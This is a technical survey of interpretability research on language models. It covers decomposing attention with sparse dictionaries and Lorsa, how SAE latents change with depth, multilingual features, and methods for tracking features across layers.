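Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, addressed the last two problems by training on the attention pattern. Much of the variation in attention scores is irrelevant because it affects tokens that get almost no attention. They therefore trained two dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the pattern after the softmax. Both dictionaries read the normalised residual stream. They then trained a mask to remove unnecessary pairs of query and key features.

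In three layers of GPT-2 Small, each dictionary had 2,400 latents, of which 14 to 20 were active per token. In each layer, the mask removed over 99.9% of about 69 million combinations of query latent, key latent and head, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. The attention patterns remained accurate, but many query-key pairs were hard to interpret, and 80% to 95% of the latents were dead. The researchers suspect that attention uses relatively few features, though they also blame their training.

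### Replacing heads with thousands of sparse units

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the layer's heads instead of analysing them. Zhengfu He and colleagues train it to predict the attention output from the residual stream entering the layer, over a whole passage. Each unit works like a very narrow head:

1. It computes attention weights $a_{ij}$ from queries and keys, as an ordinary head does.
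2. It reads a single number from each earlier position, $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$.
3. It takes the weighted sum $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.
4. If $z_i$ is among the $K$ largest at that position, it adds $z_i w_o$ to the output, where $w_o$ is the unit's fixed output direction.

The training loss is the squared difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's output. The researchers trained replacements for every layer of two models, on 800 million tokens for each.

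| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original → Lorsa | 2.25M → 18M | 64M → 512M |

A Lorsa unit has its own rule for where to attend, which a latent in an output dictionary lacks. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two original heads. To find out what guides its attention, researchers trained SAEs on the replacement layer's input and removed latents one at a time. On the query side, the important latents marked the current token as a word such as "thank" or "with". On the key side, they marked the token as "you" and the token just before it as one of those words.

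The arithmetic units in Llama-3.1-8B each respond to many numbers, but several together can identify one. On "36+62=", one unit responds to a first number between 27 and 43, another to a first number ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a first number ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in a similar way.

Lorsa generally leaves more variance unexplained than an SAE on the same layer's output, as expected, because an SAE receives the vector it reconstructs, while Lorsa has to predict it. Their automated interpretability scores were about equal, with ties in 15 of 24 comparisons, Lorsa higher in six and SAEs higher in three. Most Lorsa units were inactive, which is also a problem with attention SAEs.

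The more serious limitation is that 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share each set of query and key weights, so their rules for where to attend aren't independent. The training loss also measures only the output, so a unit could produce the right output while attending for different reasons than the original heads do. In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when its query and key weights started out random, compared with 12.4% when they were fixed at their original values, so it does learn something other than a copy of the original weights.

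Lorsa can be combined with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP sublayers. These combined models date to February 2026, according to the documentation of *Llamascopium*, a software package from the same research group, OpenMOSS. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers combined models for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention.

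### Giving each feature its own mix of heads

Anthropic's multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues describe, keep the model's own attention patterns but let each feature combine them differently. An encoder reads the residual stream at every source position and computes feature activations $f_m(x_j)$. Each feature also has a learned weight $c_{m,h}$ for each head, and these weights determine how its activations move to other positions:

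$$y_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{m,h}\, a_{ij}^h\Big) f_m(x_j)$$

If a feature gives two heads weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and these heads place 80% and 20% of their attention on a token, the feature's combined weight for that token is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The head weights can be negative, so a feature can also subtract one head's attention pattern from another's.

The researchers trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clear patterns, such as one that attends to the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many used nearly identical mixtures of heads.

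Unlike an output dictionary, this method shows both where a feature reads information and where it writes that information, and the mix of heads stays the same for every text. But the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how they form. It is also less convenient to train because it needs whole passages, whereas an output SAE can train on one position at a time.

### A head that matches sounds

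In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues apply the pairwise method to ordinary text. For any two tokens, the tool can list the feature pairs that contribute most to a head's score and the features the head then copies. The features come from a 10-million-latent crosscoder, so the tool depends on a large dictionary of the model's internal state.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of poetry, to the line break after "dream". A standard induction head would attend to the token after an earlier "gleam", but the word doesn't appear earlier. The strongest pair of query and key features matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a standard induction head would. A dictionary trained on attention outputs could show that the head promotes a line break, but not that rhyme determined where it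 copied from.

The evidence for this example comes from attribution and attention patterns, not from an intervention. In a related result, He and colleagues used Lorsa to find induction units that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

The attended token can also be misleading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest feature pair matches an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambia feature on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

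This fits a wider pattern in which the head avoids matching members of the same set. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. But many of the head's ordinary examples don't clearly fit the pattern, so it describes only part of what the head does.

Explaining individual cases also doesn't give a general rule. The pairs for the head that joins "1" to "776" suggest that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

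### Can a match be a single pair of directions?

An output latent has one direction, but a rule for where to attend may need several. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn attention patterns from pairs in which one query direction interacts with only one key direction. They struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 without using too many active pairs. Roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that single pairs can't capture attention faithfully, though poor training could also explain the results.

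Lorsa gives some support to this, since its reconstructions became much worse when He and colleagues made the queries and keys narrower than those of the original heads. Narrower subspaces can still be useful for particular kinds of match. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds interpretable low-dimensional subspaces, including some for categories of meaning.

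Luger and colleagues guess that many attention features might need only two to six dimensions, but some might need nearly the full width of a head. Their candidate for a wide feature is a head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions and also picks out relevant content in sentiment classification and dialogue, with a different set of features each time. A dictionary of single directions would split this behavior into many small rules, even if the model uses one general rule.

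## How do feature types change with depth?

The evidence roughly fits a common account in which dictionaries find words and word fragments in a model's early layers, abstract concepts in the middle, and words again near the end. This account is plausible because the residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. However, latents that match particular tokens play different roles at the two ends of a model. Much of the evidence about the middle layers shows only that latents there don't match particular tokens, which doesn't make them abstract.

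### Attention heads in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues surveyed the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and described the kinds of latents that heads in different layers rely on.

| Layers | Main kinds of latent | Also present |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens and two-token sequences | Specific verbs, fragments of names, some tracking of short and long context |
| 4–9 | Grammatical and semantic groups, such as families of related verbs | In the later of these layers, phrases about reasoning, justification, time and distance |
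| 10–11 | Some complex concepts, such as counterfactuals and tense | In layer 11, mostly grammatical adjustments and completions of two-token sequences |

Features become more syntactic again mainly in the last layer. Some latents in the early layers already track context rather than just tokens.

The table summarises one person's reading of ten latents per head, and differences in sparsity may contribute to the pattern. The SAEs for layers 0 and 11 average 3 and 8 active latents per token, compared with 15 to 21 for the layers between. Gao and colleagues found that residual stream latents are easier to explain as token patterns when fewer are active at once. Having so few active latents could make the first and last layers look simpler than they are, or those layers could need fewer active latents because their outputs are simpler.

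### The residual stream in GPT-2 Small

Gao and colleagues compared residual-stream SAEs from different layers of GPT-2 Small, using two tests of what the latents represent. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 32 active per token.

The first test looks for simple text patterns. For a passage that activates a latent, an automated method finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates it, then checks which tokens in that stretch can be replaced by any other token. The result is a pattern such as "from … to", and the score depends on how well such patterns predict the latent's activity on other text. The second test uses 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, the researchers find the single latent that best predicts the answer.

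Latents from earlier layers were easier to explain with text patterns, while later layers did better on the classification tasks. Removing a later latent also affected the scores of fewer next tokens. This supports the first half of the common account, that latents become less tied to short strings of text. The pattern test is weak evidence about the second half because it uses only the input. A late latent that promotes the word "York" after many different phrases would look complex on this test, even though its effect is very specific.

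The advantage of later layers on classification may not hold in larger models. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that latents from the middle layers of Gemma 2 score slightly better than those from early or late layers.

Reconstruction changed with depth too:

- **Error in the residual stream** was lowest in the early layers and rose until the last layer, where it dropped. (A plot in the same paper shows the drop over the last two layers.)
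- **Error in the sublayer outputs** peaked around layer 6, and fell sharply at the last layer for attention.
- **Damage to the model's predictions** from inserting a residual-stream reconstruction increased with every layer, even where the error dropped.

Near the output, an SAE can miss less of the residual stream and still do more harm to the model's predictions, probably because what it misses matters more for the next token and few layers remain to compensate. This harm may not increase steadily with depth in every model. The SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B recovered performance better with depth after layer 4, although it is unclear how they measured this.

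Gao and colleagues used layer 8 for their other experiments on GPT-2 Small partly to avoid the specialisation for next-token prediction near the output, and partly because their early SAEs on the last layer had given qualitatively worse results.

### Latents for input tokens and output tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* distinguishes two ways a latent can match a token. Comparing the latent's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate it. Comparing its decoder direction with the unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into token scores, shows which next tokens it promotes.

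On either side, a latent counts as token-aligned if its ten best-matching tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. One latent from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B meets these criteria, with "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its best-matching tokens. The researchers call such latents semantic, but the test would exclude many latents that represent broad concepts.

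In Gemma 2, about a quarter of residual-stream latents are token-aligned on the output side. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sides behave quite differently:

- Alignment with output tokens starts near zero and climbs to over 50% of latents at the last layer.
- Alignment with input tokens is very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model.

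The models differ because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, whereas Llama-3.1-8B uses two separate matrices. In Gemma, a direction that marks "trust" as the current word will also tend to promote "trust" as the next word. Gemma's U-shaped curve probably combines two groups of latents that are separate in Llama. A latent for a word in layer 1 and a latent for the same word in the last layer are both concrete, but the first represents a word in the input and the second represents a predicted next word.

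The percentages depend on thresholds, which the researchers set using a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The shapes of the output-side curves barely changed with much stricter or looser thresholds. When a language model judged samples of the latents without seeing their classification, its judgments mostly matched the test's results.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition that requires a latent to respond mainly to one complete word and its variants. Of the 294,912 latents in a set of residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 Small, only 364 qualified, and 91% of those were in layer 0. In Gemma models, such latents were spread over layers 0 to 4.

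The count depends heavily on the definition. With looser thresholds and word fragments included, 7,171 of the GPT-2 latents qualify, about 20 times as many. Llama Scope's SAEs seemed to have almost none, but when the researchers compared decoder directions with token embeddings, they found 2,872 in its SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. All 2,872 activated on the expected token at least once in a sample of text, so the near absence was partly a result of the first test. The second test can't replace the first for studying depth, because it sets a separate threshold for each layer and selects at most 1% of that layer's latents.

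Cho and colleagues also removed single-token latents from Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. This lowered the model's score for the token by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing early latents disrupted later layers about seven times as much in total as removing late ones. But early latents in this 26-layer model also have roughly seven to nine times as many layers after them, so the disruption per layer may hardly differ. The increasing effect on the output is better evidence that the latents' role changes with depth.

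Features also become less tied to single tokens with depth outside language. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studies a model trained on medical records, whose tokens fall into categories such as laboratory results and medications. At layer 0, 45.7% of latents responded to a single type of token. At layer 6, the average latent responded to 29.9 types, and only 4.4% of latents were confined to one category. Counting token types requires no labels, but a latent that responds to many types could be incoherent rather than abstract.

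### Language-specific and shared latents

Multilingual text offers a clearer test of abstraction, because a latent for an idea should respond to it in any language. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the input of one MLP and help predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones. For each latent, they calculated

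$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the latent's active passages that are in language $l$. A latent that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

The average score, weighted by how often each latent activates, was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training data. It also held with no English at all, when the score peaked at layers 5 and 6, so the sharing in the middle layers doesn't depend on English as a common language. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in a model with only four layers, where all layers had similar scores.

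Results from MLP-output SAEs seem at first to differ for the early layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for latents specific to one of 15 languages. Among about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B, they found 540, mostly in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Language-specific latents in Gemma 2 showed similar trends.

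The results probably differ because the studies count different latents. Andrylie and colleagues considered only latents active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. A latent for the French word "maison" is specific to French but active on far too few tokens to qualify. Harrasse and colleagues include such latents and note that language-specific latents in early layers often represent single tokens. Early layers can therefore have many latents for words in one language but few for a language as a whole.

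The cutoff also makes it hard to know what the widely shared latents represent. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the most frequently active latents at layer 8 track a token's position in the text. Latents like these would count as shared by all languages without representing any concept.

In the residual stream, latents for a language depend more on context in deeper layers. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) replaced the noun at the end of a sentence with its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latents more strongly after Spanish text than it did alone, and the latents for its own language less strongly. Both effects were larger in deeper layers. The test used only five sentences per language, but the researchers found the same patterns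 in other models. A late latent for Spanish therefore reflects the language of the surrounding text as well as that of the current word, which is useful for predicting what comes next.

Counting latents can still miss the point at which a model chooses a language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied passages that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the good case into the bad one, one layer at a time. This revealed three steps in the 34-layer model:

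1. Around layers 15 and 16, the copied vector could switch the output to English, even when it came from a different passage. It carried a general preference for English but nothing about the content.
2. From layer 17, the passage mattered. In a related test with multiple-choice questions, copying from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question left it near the 25% expected from guessing.
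3. Around layer 24, the model settled on a specific language other than English.

Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A single direction reproduced the effect of the English signal, but no set of SAE latents did. The later distinction between related languages had clear latents, yet changing the residual stream at that token didn't change the output language. So whether a layer has language latents doesn't show whether the model chooses its output language there.

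### Stages of inference

The best-known general account of depth comes from experiments without dictionaries. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Most of the models' top predictions survived, but changing the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. From these and other tests, on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they propose four stages:

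1. **Detokenization.** The model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in the early layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up features from context but makes little progress towards a prediction. Applying the final matrix to the stream at this stage gives a poor guess at the eventual output.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, many components together turn these features into candidate next tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common.
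4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, which narrows the prediction.

Dictionary results fit the first three stages reasonably well. Latents for two-token sequences are common in GPT-2's early attention layers, where detokenization should occur. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* finds that residual-stream latents in the middle of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B interact most strongly with the queries and keys of the next attention layer. Many of these latents may do routing work. If so, they could fail to match tokens without being abstract concepts. The steady rise of output-aligned latents in Llama fits the third stage. The dictionary results covered here provide less evidence about the fourth, because they mostly concern which tokens latents promote.

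Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently. The four broad stages also leave out some structure, such as the order Qian and Scherrer found, in which the preference for English comes just before the content.

The arrangement of an SAE's decoder directions also changes with depth. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured how the variance of these directions falls from one principal component to the next in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The variance roughly follows a power law, with a slope of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. Under this fit, the 100th component has about 33% of the first one's variance at layer 0 ($100^{-0.24}$) but only about 11% at layer 12 ($100^{-0.47}$). The variance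 is therefore more concentrated in a few components at the middle layer.

Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information to represent high-level abstractions efficiently. The slopes alone don't show this, since latents for any purpose could be concentrated in the same way. Their study of relations between words supports the idea more directly. At layer 0, the main difference between word pairs was the difference in the lengths of their last tokens, while at layer 12 groups of pairs were easier to separate by meaning.

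### How much depends on the measurement?

Token patterns remain common well beyond the early layers. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens most often activate latents in early layers, while two-token sequences most often do so in later ones, and that three-token sequences are generally an adequate approximation throughout the network. By this measure, depth mostly adds one or two tokens of context. In one comparison, 24% of latents could not be activated by any single token, and these had more interesting meanings. However, a latent that the word "tumour" can activate on its own could still represent medicine in general.

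Labels can blur this distinction. An automatic labeller is usually given passages that activate a latent, and a repeated word is easier to spot in them than a shared idea or an effect on the next token. Labels can also be too general. Andrylie and colleagues show two English-specific latents from the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B whose automatic descriptions mention dates, conjunctions and idiomatic expressions but not English. Human labels have limits too. The attention survey relied on one person, and the raters could interpret only 60% of the sampled latents in layer 8. Measures that need no labels can also mislead. The apparent separation of word meanings in GPT-2 Small may only reflect growing sensitivity to context.

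*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. A language model receives ten strong activations without the name of the SAE they come from. It counts the latent as semantic only if one concept best explains at least six of them and no surface rule is enough on its own. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names and punctuation. Applying this procedure to every layer of one model would test the common account more directly than existing labels do.

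Dictionary width and sparsity also complicate comparisons between layers. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with more total latents, and fewer active at once, are generally easier to explain with token patterns. If a suite's L0 rises in the middle layers, that alone could make its latents there look less token-like. Fixing the number of active latents avoids this problem, but 32 latents may describe an early layer well and leave out much of a later one. The safest approach is to repeat the comparison at several widths and L0 values and check whether the trend holds.

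It is also unclear how to match layers between models of different depth. Researchers usually divide the layer number by the total number of layers. The table does this for several of the changes described above, counting layers from 0.

| Model | Change | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention | Complex groups begin to dominate | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | Input-aligned latents have almost disappeared | 11 of 32 | 34% |
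| 12-layer model trained without English | Latents are most widely shared between languages | 5–6 of 12 | 42–50% |
| Gemma 3 4B, residual stream | Content becomes available at the last token | 17 of 34 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B, residual stream | The model settles on a specific language | 24 of 34 | 71% |

The order is plausible, but the rows use different measures on different models, so the similar percentages in the first two could be a coincidence. Some early steps might take a fixed number of layers instead of a fixed share of the model. The four-layer model lacks the pattern, which also suggests that a network may need a minimum depth to have a separate shared stage.

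*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) offers a good way to test this. It includes residual-stream SAEs for every layer of five dense models with between 24 and 64 layers. Each SAE has 16 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with either 50 or 100 active per token. The share of input-aligned latents should fall at a similar fraction of each model's depth if the stages scale with depth, or at a similar layer number if combining tokens into words takes a fixed number of layers. Only the deepest model's SAEs come from an instruction-tuned version, so its results would need separate treatment.

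## Where do residual-stream features come from, and how long do they last?

In a per-layer suite, each layer's dictionary is trained separately, so latent 500 at layer 6 has no connection to latent 500 at layer 7. To follow a feature through the model, researchers first have to match latents between dictionaries, and their estimates of how long features last depend heavily on the matching method.

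### Three ways to match latents

The cheapest method compares decoder directions. If all directions have length 1, the cosine similarity of two latents is the dot product $d \cdot d'$, and a latent's match is whichever latent in the other dictionary scores highest. A second method runs text through the model and compares when the latents are active. The third pairs up the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

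$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Suppose a latent for dogs at layer 5 has the direction (1, 0). At layer 6, the dictionary has a latent for pet dogs with direction (0.8, 0.6) and one for working dogs with direction (0.8, −0.6). Each is active on half of the tokens that activate the original latent, at the same strength. Both get the same scores against it:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
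| Cosine similarity | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation of activations | 0.71 |
| Jaccard similarity (tokens with both active, out of tokens with either active) | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency (how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is) | 0.50 |
| Necessity (how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is) | 1.00 |

The dog latent has two successors at a cosine cutoff of 0.7 but none at 0.9. One-to-one matching pairs it with only one of the two and forces the other to pair with an unrelated leftover latent. Only necessity clearly shows that both later latents are special cases of the earlier one.

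Splits like this can depend on dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Some general features vanished at middle sizes and returned in the largest. A feature that seems to disappear between layers may therefore show up in a wider dictionary.

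Cosine similarity can also miss a persistent feature if its direction drifts. If the direction rotates by 30° at every layer, its similarity to the original is 0.87 after one layer, 0.5 after two and zero after three, even if the feature responds to the same text throughout. Similarity can also be high when two latents don't represent the same feature. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compared a small SAE before and after training and found a similarity of 0.895 between matched decoder directions, although the SAE started with random weights and its latents had not yet learned anything. This may be less of a problem for separate dictionaries with different starting weights.

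Comparing activations avoids both problems but needs a lot of text, because most latents are rarely active. One-to-one matching can also look more reliable than it is, because matching by encoder and by decoder can agree on most pairs even when few of the pairs are closely aligned (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

Some disagreement between dictionaries comes only from their random starting weights, as in the Gemma 3 4B comparison and in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). None of the three main studies of matching across layers compares two dictionaries from the same layer, so some of the turnover they report may come from training the dictionaries rather than from the model.

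### Correlated activations in GPT-2 Small

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latent activations in residual-stream SAEs from neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens. Each SAE had 24,576 latents. They first tried cosine similarity, but the early results were unpromising. They then counted a latent as passed through if its Pearson correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this cutoff by judging whether the labels of sample pairs meant the same thing.

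By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Some latents do last, such as a chain for words like "panic" that runs through the first six layers with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

With a cutoff of 0.95, the dog example would count as one disappearance and two new latents, so some of the turnover is probably latents splitting and merging. Balcells and colleagues found latents that behave like logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia is almost never active unless a layer 1 latent for the Baltic region and another for certain place names are both active.

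They also checked whether vanished features were still in the stream but missing from the next dictionary. They projected the next SAE's reconstruction error onto the old latents' directions and found no sign of the features, but this test would miss a feature whose direction had rotated.

Finally, they removed earlier latents and measured the change in later ones. The average effect was larger for more similar pairs, but the relationship was weak. Redundancy may partly explain this, since removing one of two latents that both activate a third can leave the third unchanged.

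### One-to-one matching in Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. Before matching, they divided each latent's encoder weights by its JumpReLU threshold $\theta$ and multiplied its decoder direction by $\theta$. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the length of each decoder direction reflect the typical scale of activations at that layer, which grows with depth. They then chose the pairing of latents with the smallest squared difference between weights.

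A language model compared the latents' automatic labels to judge whether each pair had the same meaning. Almost no pairs did in the first layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. From layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to uneven sparsity. L0 varies between 59 and 141 over the first five layers, and choosing SAEs with more similar L0 improved the results. But L0 is nearly constant from layer 5 onwards, so it can't easily explain failures between layers 5 and 9. Bad labels may also contribute. In GPT-2 Small, Balcells and colleagues found early latents with correlations above 0.99 but quite different labels, including one for the word "pad" that the labeller had described as padding or cushioning. However, matched latents in Gemma's early layers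 were also active together less often, so bad labels don't explain all of the weakness.

In another test, they skipped a layer. They encoded the stream before it, renamed the latents according to the pairing and decoded with the next layer's dictionary. After layer 10, this did little harm. However, reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching worked at least as well, so the result mostly shows how little a single layer changes the stream.

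### Tracing each latent to a source

Unlike these two studies, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* by Daniil Laptev and colleagues examines what the sublayers contribute, again in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the stream leaving a layer, they find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in each of three other dictionaries: the stream entering the layer ($s^R$), the MLP output ($s^M$) and the attention output ($s^A$).

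| $s^R$ | $s^M$ or $s^A$ | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried forward from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Carried forward and transformed |
| Low | At least one high | Newly written by the MLP or attention |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

Because Gemma Scope's attention SAEs come before $W_O$ and so use different coordinates, the researchers trained their own on the attention output.

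In a chain of latents about particle physics, for example, the layer 17 latent scores 0.48 against the previous residual stream and 0.79 against an MLP latent for gauge theories, and its label shifts from measurements towards gauge bosons. The researchers classify it as transformed. They classify a layer 7 latent with scores of 0.30 and 0.82 the same way, though it could just as well be called new. The cutoffs differ by layer, so the boundary between transformed and new is partly a matter of judgement.

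To count how often each origin occurs, Laptev and colleagues looked at which of a latent's three best matches were active on the same token. They used 5,000 tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. The pattern changes with depth:

| Layers | Origins of active latents |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Mostly unexplained or from the previous stream, with shares that change quickly |
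| 6–15 | Fairly stable shares |
| 16–25 | More from the previous stream. MLP-only origins peak around layer 18, then decline |

The later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features. But in the largest group overall, none of the three matches is active, so the latents' origin is unexplained. The researchers suggest sporadic activations or matching errors as the cause. A latent's origin also varies with context, so "newly written" better describes a latent's activation on a particular token than the latent itself.

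Attention rarely appeared as a source of residual-stream features in Gemma, perhaps because the researchers' own attention SAEs were poor. It was much more prominent in Llama-3.1-8B, where they used Llama Scope's dictionaries, and they suspect the Llama result is closer to the truth. The three-part pattern by depth was similar in both models.

### What did removing the sources confirm?

Laptev and colleagues then removed the matched sources of about 13,000 active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the latents switched off. Removing the closest match was much more effective than removing a random one of the five closest, so the similarity ranking carries causal information. Removing a single source had the most effect when it was the only one active. Switching off a latent with several sources usually required removing all of them.

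This supports the idea that latents are carried forward less strongly than it may seem. The layer adds its outputs to the incoming stream, so subtracting a direction from that stream also subtracts it from the outgoing stream, unless the layer compensates. A latent that reads nearly the same direction will therefore weaken almost automatically. The failures are more informative, because many latents stayed active with no remaining match, which suggests causes the method misses. The test also excluded the unexplained group.

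In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how much decoder cosine similarity misses. They looked for triples in which a latent in the incoming stream and an MLP latent together predict a latent in the outgoing stream. They then removed the MLP latent and counted the effect as strong if the outgoing latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

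| | Pythia-160M, layer 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 (highest ranked) |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, 70% of triples with an MLP cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. However, these high-cosine triples account for only 2,254 of the 38,125 strong effects, or 6%. A close match to an MLP latent is therefore good evidence that the MLP wrote the feature, but the lack of a close match is only weak evidence that it didn't.

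The 88% probably overstates the problem. It counts triples, so one outgoing latent can appear many times. The standard deviation also seems to be a low threshold for rare latents. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.1, so a change of 0.2 counts as strong. In a related test on Pythia, which measured MLP latents after removing stream latents, the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations, which would fit this explanation. The Gemma result also casts less doubt on cosine matching, although it covers only the top-ranked candidates.

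### How much of a per-layer suite is repetition?

In the GPT-2 Small results, between about 20% and just under 50% of latents pass through from one layer to the next, and 11 of the 12 dictionaries have a predecessor. So roughly 18% to 46% of the suite's latents are near-copies of a latent one layer earlier. A looser cutoff would give a higher figure. *Group-SAE* (2024) finds that features typically peak at one layer but spread considerably to neighbouring layers.

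How often features repeat across layers probably varies a lot between models. Lawson and colleagues found that the stream vectors of neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models, so features should repeat more in those models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that only 2–3% of features in a model of single-cell gene activity match one in the adjacent layer. That figure is based on decoder similarity, so it may be too low because feature directions drift between layers.

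The studies disagree about late layers. Both Gemma 2 studies found more continuity there, while Balcells and colleagues found less in GPT-2 Small. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, also found less. They fitted linear maps from earlier to later stream vectors and tested how well the maps predicted each feature's strength. Prediction was best between nearby layers and generally worse deeper in the model, even though a linear map can follow a feature whose direction has rotated.

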